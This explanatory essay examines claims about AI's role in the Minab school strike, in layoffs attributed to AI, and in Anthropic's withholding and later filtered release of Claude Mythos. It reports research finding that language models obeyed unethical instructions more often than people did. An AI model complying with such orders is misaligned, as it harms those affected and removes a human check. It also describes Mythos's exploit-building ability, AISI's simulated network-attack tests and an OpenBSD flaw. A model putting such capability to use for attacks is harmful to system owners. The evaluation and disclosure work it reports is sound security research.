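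Someone who sets a rule such as "report a higher number than the true one" has to put the lie into words, while someone who sets a goal such as "maximise profit" can later say that nobody had asked for any lying. Williamson's direction was similarly removed from Amira's B, because he set a goal for the whole country and never had to write down that a particular able pupil would lose her place at university. But he was trying to keep grades fair and was not cheating anyone.

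The researchers also gave fully unethical instructions to language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the models obeyed more often than people did. Companies have since replaced those models, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the finding suggests that organisations lose a safeguard when they automate, because a clerk who receives a dishonest order may object, leak it or later testify about it.

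### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, at least 123 of them children.

The first attempt to shift the blame was aimed at Iran, not AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration, reports that Trump made the accusation publicly long before his own government's investigation had finished. A French summary of the same events, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

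AI soon became part of the argument. By late March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that helps find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, so we can't tell from that rate how long anyone spent checking the school.

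In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan, the officials said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The cuts had gutted an office responsible for protecting civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

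Both headlines are simpler and more convenient than the account unnamed officials gave reporters. Erfan's has the Pentagon blaming AI, and the French one traces the strike to Palantir's AI, although both articles list several causes. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything. The officials had described a review, and they may have wanted to expose their superiors' mistakes rather than hide them.

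Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't necessarily contradict the officials. If an old image shows a military building where a school now stands, a program that recommends the building as a target has worked as its makers intended, but the strike is still a catastrophe. "Over-reliance" describes a mistake by the people who relied on the program. Someone decided how much checking to require, kept using old images and cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians.

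Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

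Both men may well be right about the final decision. But if the human was a junior officer with a long list of recommendations and very little time, blaming that officer would be as misleading as blaming Maven, and either way the commanders who set the pace would escape blame.

The published evidence is not enough to show which of these descriptions is accurate. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

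The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Whether it was one depends heavily on what the people involved knew and what they did to check. The most important records are therefore those that show the date of the image, who approved the target, how long that person had, and any earlier warnings. Ofqual's critics could work out for themselves why an able pupil had got a B, but the families in Minab have to rely on anonymous officials' accounts of a review they cannot read.

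## Layoffs blamed on AI

Workers who lose their jobs can rarely check the reason their employer gives. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that by the end of November 2026, US employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts that year, 21% of all the cuts they had announced.

Critics suspect that many of these employers are AI washing, or attributing to AI something that has other causes. Suppose a software company doubled its staff in 2021 and its sales have since stalled. Its chief executive wants to lay off a fifth of the workforce. If she says that customers are leaving, investors may sell their shares. If she says that she hired too many people, the board may question whether she should keep her job. But if she says that AI lets fewer people do the same work, the company looks modern and efficient. Outsiders can't easily contradict her,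 because only the company knows what its AI does.

Forecasts of AI job losses make her explanation believable. Technology leaders have predicted for years that AI will replace office workers. *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) describes this message as a sales pitch. Politicians repeat it too. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has said that experts think AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. People who expect AI to replace workers are unlikely to ask for proof when an employer says it has. Even if the forecast turns out to be right, AI may not have caused the software company's layoffs.

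### Amazon, Commonwealth Bank and Procter & Gamble

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected generative AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years" (quoted in the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*). That October, Amazon announced it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Its head of human resources told employees that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed to be leaner. Many people concluded that AI was replacing those workers.

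Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the company's culture and said years of fast growth had left Amazon with too many people and too many layers of management. The company also did not select "technological innovation or automation" as a reason on its layoff notices in New York State, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

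Amazon is therefore a poor example of AI washing, although critics often use it as one. Jassy's statements are consistent if he meant that AI would reduce the workforce later and that something else was reducing it now. He also gave investors the unflattering explanation for the current cuts. Still, Amazon mentioned AI alongside the cuts in its message to employees without explaining how the two were connected, so the message was easy to misread.

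In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest companies, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

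The bank's claim was false on the main point, because the work had not gone away. It may have been an honest mistake, since the bot existed and may well have handled some calls, and saving 45 salaries would have meant little to a bank of that size. The bank's reversal is more informative than anything Amazon did, because the bank's workers, unlike most office workers in the United States, had a union that knew how busy the phones were and a tribunal that could make the bank explain itself.

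Procter & Gamble, the American maker of household goods, announced in November 2026 that by 2030 it would shrink the workforce in its product-supply division by between 20% and 30%. It gave AI as one of its reasons. Nobody can yet compare that statement with the company's later actions.

### What the Challenger figures count

The total of 142,393 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 71,825 since 2023, when the firm began tracking this reason. The 2026 figures bring the total since 2023 to 214,218.

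These figures record what employers say. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) points out that the firm doesn't verify the causes and some announced cuts never happen.

The monthly totals also change too quickly to measure what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 112,713 cuts from January to July 2026, or about 16,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The average fell to under 3,000 a month from August to October, and the total for November was 20,992.

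A few large announcements can produce swings like these. Blumenfeld (2026) writes in *Challenger Report* that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and that Ohio led all states with 15,790. P&G is based in Ohio, so its plan probably accounts for most of both numbers. If so, cuts that one company intends to make over the next four years may make up more than half of the month's "AI job cuts".

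The annual figures are consistent with employers relabelling ordinary layoffs, but they don't prove it. Employers attributed about 88,000 more job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while cuts for all other reasons fell by half, from about 1,116,000 to 550,000. Much of that fall came from the end of DOGE's downsizing of the federal government, which accounted for about 315,000 cuts in 2025. Without those, cuts for other reasons still fell by at least 30%. Some employers may have started to say "AI" where they would once have said "economic conditions". But the figures would look the same if AI was replacing more people while other businesses had a better year.

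### New York's checkbox

Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, companies must notify New York State before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it must name the technology. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that in almost a year the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 employees, and that none of the employers had ticked the box for AI.

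The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites this as one sign that the story of AI replacing software engineers rests on AI washing. He argues that companies are more careful when a statement has legal consequences. That is plausible, and what employers tell the press and what they tell the state differ widely. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers nationwide cited AI for 4.7% of announced cuts. At that rate, notices with the box ticked would have covered about 1,300 of the New York workers.

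But the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The cuts that employers blame on AI are concentrated in a few companies, so a group of 162 employers might include none of them by chance. Employers also have reasons to leave the box empty when AI did play a part. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that the state added the question without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned before the form changed that companies might be reluctant to admit to such cuts.

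The notices also miss many layoffs. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, an employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file a notice if it lays off 25 or more people who make up a third of a site's workforce, or 250 people in total. A company that automates its help desk and dismisses 200 of the 900 people in its Buffalo office would not have to file one.

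### The people nobody hired

AI may still be affecting jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit organisation that funds retraining, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), which summarises the findings, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

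If an accounting firm that usually hires 50 graduates a year hires only 30, it has cut 20 jobs without dismissing anyone. It makes no announcement for Challenger to count and sends no notice to New York. If AI is mainly reducing employment in this way, layoff figures won't show most of its effect, and both the employers who blame AI for their layoffs and the critics who point to the empty checkbox are drawing attention away from the drop in hiring.

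The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose at about the same time and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Their best evidence that AI contributed comes from comparing industries. Where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks newer research on graduates strengthens the case that AI matters, but he too sees other causes, including the technology industry's retreat from overhiring.

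*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among RAISE US's main partners, and companies that sell AI may prefer a finding that AI isn't getting people fired. However, employers in the New York region told the New York Fed much the same thing in August 2025. Very few had laid anyone off because of AI, some had cut back on hiring, and more expected to do both. Firms have no investors to impress when they answer a central bank's survey, so their answers are probably more candid than a press release.

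A survey of workers suggests a much higher number than Challenger's. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 3% would be nearly 5 million, more than twenty times Challenger's total. Challenger misses layoffs that employers don't announce, but probably not that many. The survey result also rests on fewer than 40 people, a handful of whom may have answered carelessly. And most workers know why they lost their jobs only from what their employer told them, so if an employer falsely blamed AI and workers believed it, the survey would count those layoffs as jobs lost to AI.

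### How to tell whether AI caused a cut

A company's own records can often show why it made a particular cut, which statistics can't do. There would be a strong case that AI was the cause if the records showed that the software was already doing the work before the cut, that the company went on producing as much as before, and that it did not hire other people to do the same job.

A hypothetical insurer employs 100 people to handle 10,000 claims a month, or 100 each. It lays off 40 employees and says that AI has taken over their work. The table shows three ways the following year might go.

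| Claims handled a month | Handled by software alone | Handled per remaining employee | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 100 | AI replaced the 40 |
| 6,300 | 300 | 100 | The insurer lost customers |
| 10,000 | 300 | 162 | The remaining 60 are doing more |

In the first case the insurer's explanation is true. In the second the software does very little, and the company needs fewer people because it has less work. The third needs more investigation. If the remaining 60 use AI to draft letters and check documents, AI may have made the cut possible without handling a single claim from start to finish. If they are working evenings, or contractors are doing part of the work, the insurer has only shifted it to other people. Overtime records and contractors' invoices would help show which happened.

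Each of the three facts can mislead on its own. The insurer might handle 10,000 claims but make more mistakes, so complaints and reopened cases matter too. It might hire no replacements in its home town but hire 40 people abroad under a different job title. Even a company that passes on all three counts might have cut the jobs anyway because it was short of money, with AI only helping it cope with the loss of staff.

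Commonwealth Bank's explanation failed this test within weeks, because staff still had to answer the calls the bot was supposed to take over. *Human Resources Director* reports advice to employers that amounts to a simpler version of the test, which is that an AI plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify which work will change.

Some legislators want employers to supply this evidence. A bill in New York would require companies to describe the tasks they are automating and name the supplier of the system. That would be much more useful than a checkbox, since former employees would know whether the description was true. But the bill would also entitle workers displaced by technology to 90 days of continued pay or retraining, so an employer could save money by blaming something else. Fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations might discourage this if the state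 investigated. California has passed a law that, from July 2027, will require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged, so smaller layoffs will still go unreported.

### Cutting in anticipation

Many employers would say this test is the wrong one, because they are preparing for what AI will do rather than responding to what it has done. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, says the consumer goods makers and insurers that cited AI in November tied it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done".

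This reply is partly reasonable. AI has improved quickly, and a company that waited for proof before planning could end up with far more staff than it needed. An early warning also gives employees time to retrain or look for other work. A forecast is a good reason to hire more slowly, because the company can speed up hiring again if the forecast is wrong.

A forecast that AI will be able to do a job is a weak reason to dismiss people now. If the software will not be able to do the work for another two years, somebody has to do it in the meantime. An employer who cuts the jobs anyway is either accepting worse service or admitting that the work was not needed, and AI caused neither. A forecast also does not justify saying that AI has replaced anyone. Executives who cut jobs in anticipation of AI have made a risky business decision, and they are as responsible for it as they would be for a new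 factory or a takeover.

An employer can also keep citing the expected benefits of AI indefinitely, since they can always be a year away. The claim becomes testable only if the company says what it expects the software to do and by when. P&G has at least given a date and a range. To shrink by 20% to 30% over four years, a workforce has to lose between 5% and 9% of its people each year. If that many resign or retire anyway, P&G could reach its target by not replacing them, without dismissing anybody. It would then have little to justify, and the jobs would disappear as the Burning Glass researchers describe. If it dismisses people instead, they can ask which machines and programs had taken over their work by the day they left.

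## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos

Outsiders can't easily check an employer's claim that AI has replaced its staff, because only the employer knows what its software does. An AI company's claim that its new model is too dangerous to release is even harder to check, because few people outside the company can use the model. Anthropic made such a claim in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Some critics thought Anthropic was repeating something OpenAI had done seven years earlier.

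### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It instead published a version that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

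GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to the company hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10), so OpenAI saw less reason to hold it back. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI already knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

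OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 probably prevented little harm, because anyone with enough skill and money could have built a copy. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably, so its warning applied better to later models than to GPT-2. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who signed the 2019 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

### What Anthropic announced

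On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release similar models once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

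*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They gave Mythos a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a security flaw. Mythos read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. Another copy of Mythos then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

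One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could give a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated the number as both too low and too high. The system would then delete the last entry in a list, try to attach something to the missing entry, and crash. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

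Anthropic was more worried about Mythos exploiting flaws than finding them. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the company's previous best model had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues call this ability one of the main reasons for restricting access.

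Outsiders could check very little of this, because software makers had so far fixed less than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of its unreleased documents describing the flaws. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a document. Changing even a comma produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the document from the code. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that the company has not rewritten the text since April. Until publication, a hash proves only that Anthropic had written something down, and outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

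### The accusations

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools or given a false-positive rate (how often the model reported flaws that did not exist). In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she says that holding the model back helped the company look responsible while making it harder for experts to check its claims. She thought Anthropic could at least have given independent evaluators access. Another commentator in the same article, Ajder, did not consider the announcement "security theatre" and found its claims substantial.

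The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that Anthropic had tested Mythos with some of the usual protections switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. But he accepted that it showed a need for better regulation and security.

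David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, had made a broader accusation six months before Mythos became publicly known. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks, responding to a post by Clark, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company.

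These accusations run together four separate matters: whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said, whether the company was right to withhold it, whether it profited from the warning, and whether it escaped scrutiny. (Some critics also say that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does, which could be true even if Mythos was dangerous.)

### Was the capability real?

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tested Mythos before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

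AISI also built simulated company networks to test whether a model can link many steps into a whole attack. One of them, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower, a network modelled on industrial equipment.

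AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a later version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

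Neither network had active defenders or the security software that many companies use, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also let the models start from inside the network. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but do not show that Mythos could bring down a bank or a power grid.

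Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to thirteen) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that people who thought the two models were equal had often compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

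Marcus was therefore probably wrong that Mythos was only a small improvement, at least in building exploits. His point about protections is stronger, because the Firefox test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the barriers that normally stop a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that got through both layers of these barriers in a browser, but they did not name the browser, so outsiders could not verify the claim.

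### How many of the flaws were genuine?

In April the only published measure of the reports' quality came from contractors, who had reviewed 198 of them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the announcement "a highlight reel" and pointed out that some similar models catch nearly every real flaw but also report convincing flaws in code that has none. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that the model's 244-page technical document contained no count of the vulnerabilities and no false-positive rate.

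Anthropic supplied much of the missing information on 22 May, in a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were genuine, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

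So about one report in ten was a false alarm, and nearly a third of the genuine flaws were less serious than Mythos had rated them. The small April sample had probably made the model look better at judging severity than it was. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws still looks right, since 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900. That total assumes the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones.

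The share of reported flaws that are false alarms also depends on the software. In a well-maintained project with few flaws, false alarms can outnumber real flaws. A deepfake detector's flags are likewise less reliable when fakes are rare.

Something like this may have happened with curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and reported four that were not real. According to Epoch AI, curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems any better than earlier tools had. But while testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

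The security company AISLE reported that some small, freely available models also recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Marcus cited this kind of result but acknowledged that it came from a simplified set-up. Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It could not tell how much of the rise was due to a better model and how much to the money that Anthropic and others were suddenly spending on searching for vulnerabilities. It concluded that Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at building exploits, but not clearly better at finding flaws for a given budget.

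### Was Anthropic right to hold it back?

Smaller models can find flaws too, which weakens the case for withholding Mythos but doesn't remove it, because an attacker needs an exploit as well as a flaw. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model because he was not a partner, thought the risks were credible and the restriction was a reasonable way to give defenders more time. Schneier and Lie also took the decision as a sign that Anthropic was serious.

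The extra time was too short to fix most of the flaws Mythos had found. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers had fixed 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives totals for all severities of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 known to be fixed. Some fixes may have gone unannounced, and the usual 90-day deadline had not passed for most of the flaws. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

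Anthropic could have kept the model from the public and still let more outsiders test it. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. These specialists know software that the fifty or so chosen organisations do not, and attackers with the same knowledge might later use a similar model to attack that software. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

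### The release in June

A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, automatically passed risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the filters were deliberately cautious and would also divert some legitimate work.

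Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw the release as proof that the warning had been a sales technique. He described the pattern since GPT-2 as "scare, hype, release". The timing looks awkward for Anthropic, which wrote in a report on 22 May that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such a model, then released one 18 days later. Either it finished the safeguards in that time, or they were nearly ready when it wrote the report. The report also said that a general release would come in the near future, once the safeguards existed.

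Anthropic had warned about a model without adequate safeguards and released one with new safeguards, so the release does not show that the warning was false. It also does not show that the safeguards worked. If no disaster followed, the safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may never have been able to do much with the model.

GPT-2 was a better test in this respect because OpenAI eventually published the whole model. Anyone could run it without restrictions, so the absence of misuse was some evidence that it was fairly harmless. Fable 5 runs behind Anthropic's filters. To know whether the filters work, outsiders would need to see how often skilled testers get past them and how the unfiltered model would have answered the blocked requests. Penn said that testers inside and outside the company had tried to break the safeguards before release, but outsiders can learn little from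 that without the results.

The June release also changed the reason for thinking the public was safe. In April, Anthropic had stressed giving defenders time to repair their software. Maintainers had repaired so little by late May that much of the protection in June must have come from the filters.

### The training delay in November

In November Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law on the most capable AI models and described steps the company was already taking voluntarily.

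Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

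As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. The wait was meant to slow a cycle in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Some outside forecasters think these measures are too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

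*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days if it lasted 14 days and by 126 days if it lasted 60. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

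Gould and Bostock's figures depend on one group's model, which nobody can yet check against events. They cover the waiting period, not the six-week training delay. That delay could be useful even if it hardly postpones advanced AI, provided Anthropic uses it to make its AI model harder to steal, which was one of the company's stated aims.

### Did the company profit?

Anthropic probably gained from the warning, but it is hard to say how much. Marcus writes that the company's valuation jumped after the Mythos announcement, though a more capable model would have pleased investors anyway. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. But for two months Anthropic sold its best model to almost nobody and gave much of its use away. That free use was worth $100 million at list prices, though it probably cost the company less to provide.

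Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). A delay should normally hurt a company in a race, so investors may have thought that the caution would help Anthropic's reputation or cost too little to matter. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had been volatile since Anthropic went public earlier that month. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf had argued in September that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot coincide. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observed that Amodei was worried enough to ask for a slowdown but not to delay the share sale.

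Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is true only if a rule serves Anthropic at the public's expense. Amodei wants laws requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily, so a law would impose costs on its competitors that Anthropic already bears. A company would want such a law if it were trying to hold back its rivals, but also if it sincerely thought the precautions were necessary and did not want to fall behind by taking them alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture for its views on regulation.

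So far the government's response does not look much like capture. Amodei writes that a White House accord has recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry, so his ideas have had some influence. But Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's as well. If this is right, officials' concern about powerful models cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best models.

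### Did it escape scrutiny?

Anthropic did not give most outsiders the means to test its claims about Mythos. It took six weeks to publish a false-positive rate, and by then newspapers had already told the public how alarming the model was. Unlike the imaginary company whose model disabled a hospital's computers, Anthropic was not accused of hiding an accident.

But Anthropic kept the model only partly secret. A British government institute tested it and published the results, including its failures. Partners such as Mozilla and the maintainers of curl reported what they had found, even when it was unimpressive. Software makers could confirm or reject each flaw Anthropic reported to them, and the company had been discussing the model with American officials. This resembles the solution of showing dangerous material only to a few trusted people.

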